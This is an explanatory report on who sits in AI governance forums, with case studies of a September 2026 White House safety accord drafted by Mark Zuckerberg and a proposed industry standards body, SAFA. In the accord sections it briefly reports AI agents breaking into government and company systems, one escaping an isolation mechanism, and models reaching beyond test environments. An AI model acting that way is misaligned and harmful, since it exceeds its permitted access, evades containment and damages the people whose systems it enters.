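# Who should have seats in AI governance forums besides the largest technology companies

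## What a seat in an AI governance forum gives its holder

AI governance is the work of making rules for artificial intelligence and making sure that companies and public bodies follow them. Parliaments pass some of these rules, but many others take shape elsewhere. *The sites & actors of AI Governance* (2024), a note from the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, lists ethics councils, industry schemes, licence terms, standards bodies, international organisations, regulators' offices and summits. A forum is any such setting where people meet to shape a rule. Large technology companies take part in most kinds of forum, and people disagree about who else should.

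A seat is a recognised place in a forum, which may carry a vote, a share in the drafting, a right to speak or only a right to watch. Many forums describe themselves as multi-stakeholder, meaning they give places to several kinds of party, usually government, business, academia and civil society (organisations that are neither government nor business, such as rights groups, consumer groups and charities). Global Partners Digital's *Opening Multilateralism* (2025) traces the principle to the way the internet came to be run. Describing a forum as multi-stakeholder does not specify what each party may do there.

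### Where a party can enter

The *Code of Good Practice for Civil Participation in the Decision-Making Process* (2019) comes from the Conference of INGOs, the assembly of international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states. It divides a decision into seven steps, from first ideas to later revision. It also lists four levels of participation, from least to most intense: information, consultation, dialogue and partnership. Partnership can include writing parts of the text together. For AI rules, five stages are enough: setting the agenda, drafting, commenting, voting and oversight.

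Whoever sets the agenda decides which problems a rule will deal with. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts early in 2024 about how companies influence US policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more often than any other channel. A company can set the agenda by running a workshop for legislators on which harms are pressing, or by publishing a voluntary safety policy that officials later take as their starting point.

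Drafting power is the ability to write or amend the text under discussion. Usually only a handful of people have it, such as an agency's lawyers, the editors of a standard, or a chair and a small secretariat. Sometimes a party with a direct stake has it, as when one of the signatories drafted the White House Accord of September 2026.

Commenting is open to far more people. A US federal agency generally publishes a proposed rule, invites anyone to comment in writing, and must consider the comments before it issues the final version, but it doesn't have to follow them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) reports Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

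A place in the drafting group gives more influence over a rule than a late comment does, as a hypothetical case shows. Five people are writing a rule that requires AI developers to report serious incidents. In the first week they define an "incident" as harm to a person after a product goes on sale. Over the next four months they build on that definition, adding a reporting deadline, a form, a scale of fines and a promise of confidentiality, each the result of a compromise. When they publish the draft for thirty days of comment, a hospital association says near misses should also count, because hospitals learn from them. The drafters may well agree, but accepting the point would mean reopening the definition and everything that depends on it, so they only shorten the reporting deadline by five days. A hospital representative in the group could have made the same point in the first week, before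 anything depended on the definition.

A vote, which comes later still, gives its holder a say over whether the text passes, and some bargaining strength before then, since drafters want it to pass. On its own, a vote only lets its holder accept or refuse what other people wrote. Renaissance Numérique points out that in intergovernmental organisations some participants vote while others have only observer status.

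Oversight begins once a rule exists and someone has to interpret it. The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, provides for an Advisory Forum at this stage. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), members may write opinions when the European Commission (the EU's executive) or the AI Board that works alongside it asks for them, and the Commission must consult the Forum, among others, when it prepares requests for technical standards. The Forum's role is only advisory. The Act also contains a balance rule, which requires the membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial share, small and large firms.

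The Commission named 174 members in June 2026, from more than 700 applications. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 of them, about a fifth, as representatives of registered non-profits. ECNL, which works on the law governing civil society, has a member in the Forum and wants civil society to have a stronger voice there. Its count doesn't settle whether the Commission kept to the balance rule, because a university may also count as non-commercial. The complaint about timing is harder to rebut, because the Commission finished choosing members nine months after applications closed, and in the meantime work on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk AI systems went ahead without the Forum's advice.

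### The candidates

Only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, know how a model behaved before release, what went into it, and what a safeguard costs to run. *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, puts industry's share of the world's notable AI models in 2024 at nearly 90 percent. But developers are not impartial about their own products. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that these companies want light obligations and stable rules. One suggested that a large company may also want its existing practice written into law, so that competitors have to match it.

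Chip and cloud companies supply computing power and want to keep selling it. They can see who is buying it and how much, though not necessarily what the customer's model does. Some firms fit more than one category. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out cloud capacity and trains frontier models, so it could take a seat in any of those three roles.

A smaller AI firm knows how a reporting duty affects a staff of twenty. It tends to want exemptions, high thresholds and affordable access to computing power that others own. It can rarely spare an employee for two years of committee meetings, which is one reason such firms rely on trade associations. Two people interviewed by Wei and colleagues warned that larger members may have more control over the associations' decisions.

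Businesses that use AI without building it, such as banks, hospitals and employers, find out what goes wrong when they use a model with real customers, but they cannot inspect the model. Their interests conflict with the developers' over who should carry the legal duties. A think-tank executive whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said one form of regulatory capture could be shifting requirements from those who develop general-purpose models to those who deploy them.

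Independent specialists are people or organisations outside the frontier developers with expertise in AI risk or security. They know how to attack and test AI systems. Most want earlier and deeper access to models, which they can get only if a company grants it or a law requires it. The AI Act gives them their own body, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The panel's fields include frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

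Auditors and insurers deal with risk as a business. An auditor can tell a drafting group whether anyone could check a proposed requirement, and has an interest in rules that make audits compulsory. An insurer knows how to price harm and would like clear liability and a record of past incidents, though that record is short for new kinds of AI failure.

Academics bring research methods and knowledge of history, and in principle they have no product to defend. They want data, funding and freedom to publish, but much of what they need belongs to the companies. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes how the concentration of data, computing power, expertise and money makes critical research hard to do without industry, and how some scholars draw company salaries while publishing under a university's name. Anyone filling an academic seat would therefore have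 to ask who pays the candidate.

Unions know which tasks AI removes from a job and how closely employers use it to monitor the workers who remain. They want a say before an employer introduces a system, but few have technical staff to match a developer's. Civil society groups hear from people affected by AI systems they never chose to use. These groups want enforceable rights and somewhere to complain, but they are usually short of money and time. Renaissance Numérique notes that some non-governmental organisations represent private interests, and gives the World Economic Forum as an example.

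In countries with little AI industry, people use AI systems built abroad. Their governments know local languages, laws and needs that a developer in California may never have considered, and they want both protection from the technology and access to it. But they have little power over companies with no offices or data centres on their territory. Renaissance Numérique observes that published codes of AI ethics lack input from what it calls Global Majority countries, broadly those of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

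Groups outside big tech have different interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists groups whose economic position AI may threaten, among them schools and universities, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies. A lawyers' association that asks for a seat may be representing clients or protecting its members' fees. A construction union may support a data centre that a residents' group opposes. Businesses also differ from one another. New York University researchers surveyed 32 private-sector actors for the Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (2026), and the largest group of respondents thought that stronger mandatory accountability would improve results for their own organisations as well as for the public. The sample is too small to represent the private sector, but it is enough to show that businesses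 do not all share one view.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators are steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. Wei and colleagues insist that influence alone is not capture, since a company may persuade an agency to do something useful. A bad rule alone is not capture either, since an agency may write one without any company's help. Identifying capture therefore requires deciding what the public interest is, which is difficult, and their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. In early 2024, most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many worried about the level of industry influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI is prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators,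 and a few firms hold most of the resources.

Of the three common forms of capture, dependence on the industry's information is the hardest to see from outside. A regulator who wants to know how a model works must often ask the company that built it, and the company chooses what to hand over. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees noted that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former congressional staffer in the same study said that companies like to fight over technical details, where they have statistics that officials lack. This dependence does not seem to arise through public comments. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, and found that universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Researchers cannot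 make a similar count for private meetings and unpublished test results, which leave no such record.

The movement of staff between regulator and industry, often called the revolving door, works through friendships, shared assumptions and the prospect of a next job. Two of the interviewees separately raised Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the AI start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from requirements. Mistral was a young company, so the practice is not limited to the largest companies. How common it is remains unclear. Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles and found ten instances of the revolving door, six of them American. Only four of the ten came from a more systematic sample of 75 Reuters articles; the rest came from 25 articles that the researchers had drawn from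 their own collection of stories about the subject. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study disagreed about whether the revolving door was yet a serious problem, and some expected it to grow once agencies had AI rules to enforce.

Lobbying resources are easier to measure, at least in the United States, where the law requires disclosure. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Washington watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from the Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that wants tighter limits on election spending, counts more than $180 million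 that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. These sums reflect effort, and they buy presence, because a company with forty lobbyists can attend every meeting. They do not measure what the companies obtained, and POGO itself notes that some of the firms favour more oversight.

### Four questions to ask of any forum

Who held the pen? Whom did the drafters consult? Who was absent? What changed in the text?

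A minister may sign a document that an adviser wrote from a company's outline, so it matters who produced the first version and who could change it afterwards. The date and form of a consultation matter as much as who is invited, because a two-hour hearing on a finished draft and a monthly working group both count as "consultation". A party may be absent because nobody invited it, the invitation came too late, it could not afford to come, or it preferred to stay away, and these causes call for different remedies.

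Forums are worst at showing what a participant changed in the text. In 2026 the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes companies and human rights groups, co-hosted a meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Four discussion groups there made much the same complaint, that international forums have created places to talk but have not been open about how the talk affects the outcome. Where successive drafts are public, a reader can compare them for clauses that appeared or vanished after a party spoke. But a rule may match a party's wishes only because the drafters already wanted the same thing. The best evidence is a draft from before the party spoke, a record of what it asked for, and a later draft with the drafters' reasons for the change.

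## The White House Accord of September 2026, drafted by one of its signatories

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a page of voluntary safety promises that President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Trump called the promises "morally binding" and compared the document to a constitution, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg produced the draft. He is the chief executive of Meta, which trains frontier models and is one of the six companies that made the promises.

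"Super intelligence" here means AI. Researchers usually keep the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than any person, but on the day of the signing Trump ordered the federal government to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, an essay critical of the accord, notes that the order gives the new term the same definition US law already gave the old one.

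### From a state dinner to a signed page

On 24 September Trump gave a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026) lists Zuckerberg among the guests, along with Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and the heads of OpenAI, Google and other technology companies. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea for the accord came from a conversation Zuckerberg had that evening.

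*Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) combines Gold's report with one from Politico. Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. After talking to Johnson, Zuckerberg discussed with Huang what principles the executives might bring to their next meeting with Trump, a White House lunch the following Tuesday. Zuckerberg sent round a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support for it among the guests.

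Politico spoke to five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text before the lunch. The reports do not name these sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. Still, two news organisations arrived at the same account, so the claim that Zuckerberg started the document is fairly well supported. The evidence about the officials' role is much weaker, because the account gives neither their names nor their departments.

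The only reported drafters were a frontier developer, the company that sells chips to much of the industry, and some officials. The other dinner guests could read the draft and presumably object to it. The signing took place five days after the dinner, with no public comment period.

### Who was at the lunch

Six companies signed the accord. Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed in place of its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was in San Francisco for the company's developer conference.

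Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies rent out the computing power that other firms use to train and run models, so the accord leaves out two of the main suppliers of AI services. Without their signatures, it is also harder to describe the text as the position of the whole industry.

The lunch had 31 guests, according to *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026). *白宫AI闭门会，史上最贵一桌饭，马斯克、黄仁勋左右护法* (汤, 2026), a Chinese report on the seating plan, also lists the heads of the chip companies Broadcom and Micron, the software companies Palantir and ServiceNow, and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Johnson and members of Trump's cabinet were there. Apple was not invited, according to the Chinese report.

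Nobody named in these accounts came from a union, a civil society group, a university or a small AI developer. The accounts name only about half of the 31 guests, so this is strong evidence that attendance was lopsided but weaker evidence that nobody from these groups attended. Among the guests, Palo Alto Networks comes closest to an independent specialist, since it has security expertise and does not belong to a frontier developer. But it is also a large company that sells security products, and the reports on the drafting do not say that it helped write the text.

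Some of the people missing from these accounts had recent, first-hand knowledge of what the accord was meant to prevent. Görgen describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. OpenAI did not notice the intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory. In July, OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a much smaller firm that hosts open AI models. In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. The company learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

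Transluce could have explained to the drafters how an outsider detects an intrusion that a company's own monitoring has missed. Hugging Face or the Australian government could have asked them how soon a developer must warn a victim. None of the reports mentions such conversations, though a five-day timetable does not rule them out.

### Four layers of control

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which carries a report from the Indian news agency ANI, sets out the text almost clause by clause. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and it consists mainly of four layers of controls and audits.

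The first layer is the company's own controls. During training and after release, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that any problems are fixed.

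In the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator, chosen by the company, separately assesses the same controls. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes the clause as a call for AI laboratories to appoint one. The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find. Zuckerberg confirmed, in remarks that Görgen cites, that the committee belongs to each company's own board.

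A hypothetical audit shows where the accord could fail. An outside evaluator discovers that a company switched off part of its monitoring during a week of testing because the alerts were slowing the work down. She reports this to the board committee, which asks the executives to respond. They answer that the test is over and that stricter monitoring would delay the next release by a month. If the committee sides with her, the company changes its practice and the accord has worked. If it sides with the executives, she has nobody else to report to under the accord, and the company can hire a different evaluator the next year. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a sanction, and none of the clauses that webindia123 reproduces requires the company to publish her findings.

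Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets requirements for those auditors, and investors can read their opinions. The accord has no equivalent, and it does not name a standard for the evaluator to apply, although at least one was available. Deutscher mentions a framework for AI safety audits that AIUC, a start-up, released in 2025 after consulting several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large US firms. The reported clauses also do not define "independent". An independent director is usually one with no executive job at the company, but a founder who controls the shareholders' votes ultimately chooses those directors too.

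Stan notes that the accord has no penalties and no timeline. A company could wait until 2028 to appoint its auditor without breaking it. Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be. Trump said that the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues, but those agencies enforce laws, and the accord is not a law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

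The promises still have some value. Before September an outsider could only guess whether xAI, for example, accepted that an external evaluator should check its controls. Now a customer or a journalist can ask Musk who the evaluator is. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can also act against companies that mislead customers, which might include a company that advertises a promise while ignoring it.

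### What can be traced to the authors

The reports establish that Zuckerberg proposed a joint pledge and circulated a draft, but they do not identify who wrote each clause. Without that draft to compare with the signed version, readers can only infer where most of the wording came from.

The title is the exception, because the phrase "Super Intelligence" came from Trump's campaign to rename the technology. Almost certainly, either the administration supplied it or Zuckerberg adopted it to please the administration.

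The accord is a pledge with no public enforcer, which fits what both Zuckerberg and Trump wanted. Semafor reported that Zuckerberg, Musk and the venture capitalist David Sacks persuaded the White House in May 2026 to call off an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models. In June, Trump signed an order that lets developers volunteer their models for government vetting before release (Fortune, 2026). At the lunch, he stressed self-regulation over government rules, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), which names Huang and Sacks as his advisers on AI. If Zuckerberg, Huang and the officials all preferred self-regulation, this part of the text would have come out much the same whichever of them wrote it.

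Mascellino connects the sentence about hacking to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported models that reached beyond their test environments. It is not known who wrote the sentence, but any of those companies, or an embarrassed official, might have asked for it.

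The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". No published evidence shows who proposed this sentence. Amodei is an obvious candidate, since he had given John Thune, the Senate majority leader, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks the day before the lunch. Johnson is another, since he leads a chamber that would have to pass such a law. Zuckerberg may equally have included it from the start to make the accord easier for everyone to sign.

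The accord is a clear case of a company with a direct stake holding the drafting power. The effect of that power is hard to measure here, because Trump's preferences suggest that a text written by officials alone might not have been much stricter.

### Regular meetings between competitors

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, and to update them as models become more capable. This may be the accord's most useful clause for companies that compete with one another.

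US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to fix prices or hold back products, because such agreements hurt customers. A safety agreement can look similar. If three developers agree not to release any model above a certain capability level until it passes a shared test, they may prevent an accident, but they also keep products off the market. If the test costs ten million dollars, the agreement may also keep a smaller competitor out of the market.

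For weeks before the lunch, frontier developers had called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety, according to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), an opinion article that argues for more democratic oversight. Austin thinks the meetings clause looks like "a soft antitrust waiver", because the president signed a document that approves the meetings in advance. The waiver would be only "soft" because a president's signature on a voluntary pledge does not change the statute, and state governments and private companies can still bring antitrust cases. The clause mainly shows that the current administration does not object to the meetings, and the administration could change its mind.

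The next morning, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had attended the signing, announced that his agency had opened an industry-wide inquiry some weeks earlier, which covered several of the signatories. The inquiry concerns possible harm to consumers, not the meetings. But the FTC also enforces competition law, alongside the Justice Department, and Austin argues that the administration can now choose which kinds of coordination to approve and which to threaten. It could tolerate a common standard for audits but punish an agreement to slow development. Trump had already threatened the companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development.

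This reading is plausible, though it relies on the order of events more than on any evidence of a plan. The FTC opened the inquiry before the state dinner, when the accord did not yet exist, and may simply have had good reasons to look into harm to consumers. But the risk Austin describes does not depend on a plan, because companies that know an official can investigate them will think about what that official wants before they agree on a standard.

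Other parties at the meetings could reduce both dangers. A small developer would notice early if only a company with thousands of staff could follow a proposed practice. A consumer group or an independent specialist could testify that an agreement to delay a release was about safety, not prices. The reported text mentions no outside participants, published minutes or comments on the resulting standards. Three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were also planning their own standards body, and Görgen found it unclear whether the accord would absorb that body or exist beside it.

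### Speed, agreement and a first step

Johnson gave the fullest defence of the accord in his remarks after the lunch, published as *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). He had urged such a meeting for weeks. Congress, he said, had tried a slower approach. A bipartisan House task force started work in February 2024 and published its principles and proposals that December, and a Senate group produced a 31-page statement in May 2024. But Congress still could not agree, and the technology changed so fast that much of this work was soon obsolete. The industry had also been unable to agree, but the leading companies reached some agreement at the lunch.

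Basu describes Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, while Zuckerberg and Musk had helped to stop an oversight order four months earlier, yet all three signed the same document. Because these rivals accepted outside evaluators in principle, none of them could easily argue that the idea was unworkable, which might make a later law easier to pass.

Speed is a good reason to skip a four-month consultation, but a weaker one for consulting nobody outside the industry and the government, since a page takes only a few minutes to read. Zuckerberg sent his draft to busy chief executives before the lunch. Emailing it to three or four independent specialists would not have delayed the signing, and one of them might have asked who else an auditor could report to if the board did nothing.

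The agreement also required little change from its signatories. Deutscher reports that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies, and rivals find it easier to agree on what they already do. Those practices had not always worked. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. A text that required more, such as reports to a public authority, might have lost some of the signatures, and a critic has to accept that risk. However, Microsoft and Amazon did not join even this less demanding agreement.

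The accord is a first step only if someone feels bound to go further, and its text commits nobody to seek legislation. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start", and Amodei used the same words. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Görgen objected that the companies that had failed to control their own systems had gained the president's endorsement to police themselves, and that the governments of other countries, one of them already a victim, had no part in the decision.

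### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the lunch, Trump also floated a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, without settling its members or powers. On 4 October he announced a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts Clayton in charge, while Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names Clayton and Ferguson as joint heads. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Other members include the defense secretary, Sacks, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

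None of these eight people represents a union, a charity, a university or a smaller company. That is normal for a government task force, and it at least puts public officials rather than companies in charge of the work. But the membership leans towards security and economic policy. Ferguson's position is also awkward because, as Austin points out, he helps manage the government's relationship with companies that his own agency is investigating.

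Trump promised that the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, providers of critical infrastructure (such as power and water companies) and AI companies. This is a wider range of groups than reporters named among the guests at the lunch. Religious organisations and infrastructure providers rarely appear on such lists, and infrastructure providers would have to deal with the damage if an AI system attacked a power grid. The Associated Press's version of the list does not mention unions, academics or independent security specialists, though a few of them might qualify as public interest groups.

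The promise is to consult, and it came after the companies had signed the accord, so it cannot change that text. It could change the Force's own report, which is due within 120 days, or around 1 February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. According to Ruberry, the report will cover AI's risks and opportunities and determine what the federal government is responsible for. A water company that first meets the Force in late January will probably be too late to influence the report.

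## A standards body founded by three AI companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up an organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to write safety standards for the most capable AI models. The plan became public on 24 September 2026, five days before the three companies signed the White House Accord. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a body without government oversight that would open by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

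SAFA would be a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to write and apply rules for its own members, sometimes under a public regulator. The three companies originally hoped for one that a federal agency would oversee.

### How the plan lost its federal overseer

Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, proposed a federally supervised body of this kind in April 2026. Google published its own version in June, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which calls for a "frontier AI regulatory organization" and points to bodies such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. Google noted that these private bodies write binding rules, but that a government agency supervises them and can veto what they do.

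On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, put the idea to a wider audience. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers send their models to a standards body up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough.

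Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His rivals mostly welcomed the essay. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful" and that even David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, saw merit in it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger, a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

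Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says the plan would have given Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger joint role in setting the standards. This would have given banks real influence as businesses that fear AI-assisted cyberattacks. The report does not mention a similar role for other AI users.

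The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body circulated in the Trump administration in August. Hess (2026) writes in *US still pinning down AI approach* that progress on the order had reportedly stopped by 28 August.

Accounts of the reason differ. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the order did not win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's September story, points to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea.

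*Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) reports a more specific account, which an unnamed White House official gave to Business Insider. In this account, Trump telephoned Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August. Zuckerberg raised objections but did not ask him to drop the plan. He argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach. The account depends on that one official, but the tactic makes sense because someone who expects a regulator to exist anyway has good reason to care who sits on it.

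According to 李, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three were already talking before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work.

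The biggest known change between the summer proposals and SAFA is the loss of federal oversight. The companies had publicly asked for that oversight, which makes it hard to portray SAFA as a simple escape from regulation, but they chose to go ahead without it. Even the government's version would have left much of the work to industry. In early September, Constantin (2026) observed in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would run both models under consideration.

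### Tasks and candidates

SAFA's working group has three main tasks in mind: supporting outside testing of models before release, writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and setting qualifications for independent auditors. It would also turn the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

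The group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. 李 reports that some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to keep up, but nobody had worked out how the two bodies would divide the work.

Certifying auditors may be SAFA's most important task. SAFA could supply the standard for external auditors that the White House Accord lacks. The companies an auditor examines, or a body they founded, would then both pay and license her. GAAIA, a bill in Congress, would separate these two roles. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that CAISI would license the auditors and frontier developers would have to hire one. The auditor would also judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, though the bill apparently could not force the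 company to follow her advice.

Google's June paper proposes that a company could respond to an audit's findings and plan its corrections before the auditor finished the report. The report would then go confidentially to the new regulator, which a federal agency would supervise. Confidentiality is reasonable for a report that describes how to break into a system. But if SAFA adopted the same procedure without an overseer, the only readers might be the company, its auditor and an organisation that the company helped to found.

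The working group had discussed several well-known people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. 李 names Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

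The list is provisional, and the group had not yet approached everyone on it. 金融界 reports that the companies had contacted Krishnan about the chief executive's job. The list includes people from both main US parties and people with serious technical expertise. None of the six is known for representing workers, consumers or smaller AI developers, and all built their careers in the United States.

As far as public reports show, SAFA had not opened by early December 2026. The most detailed accounts were still from late September, and the founders had not published a charter, a budget or a list of members.

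### Who decides what counts as "frontier"

SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. Some people in the industry fear that the founders could use this power to keep rivals out, especially developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who drafts the rules, which companies take part and who benefits, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with all three founders, so Gomez has an interest too.

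The summer proposals exempt smaller developers, and a company outside the scheme pays none of its costs, so the worry may seem odd at first. Hassabis would leave out any model below the frontier, such as one from a start-up or a university. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in SAFA's first round of assessments either.

But a company below the threshold today may cross it in two years. Suppose the founders require developers to be able to shut down a model within a day of a serious incident. The founders can comply easily because they run their models on their own servers. If a firm of forty people then releases an open-weight model that crosses the threshold, it cannot shut down the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. The firm has to stop publishing its weights or stay out of any market where customers expect SAFA's approval.

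The founders might sincerely believe in that rule. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could have dangerous abilities that no government could control. If he is right, the inability to recall a model is a hazard, and a rule about it would be justified even though it hurt a competitor. An open-weight developer in the drafting group could at least propose another way to reach the same goal, such as stricter tests before release. Hassabis proposed open-source representatives on the board, but it is not known whether SAFA will have any.

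*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) argues that the government supervisor, rather than the companies, should set the membership threshold, because membership determines who pays to comply and who votes on the rules. Thomas would start with any company that has trained a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which only a handful of models had reached, and later replace this with a test of what models can do. Google suggests the same starting figure but would let either a federal standards agency or the new organisation write the replacement. SAFA has no supervisor, so it would set the threshold itself.

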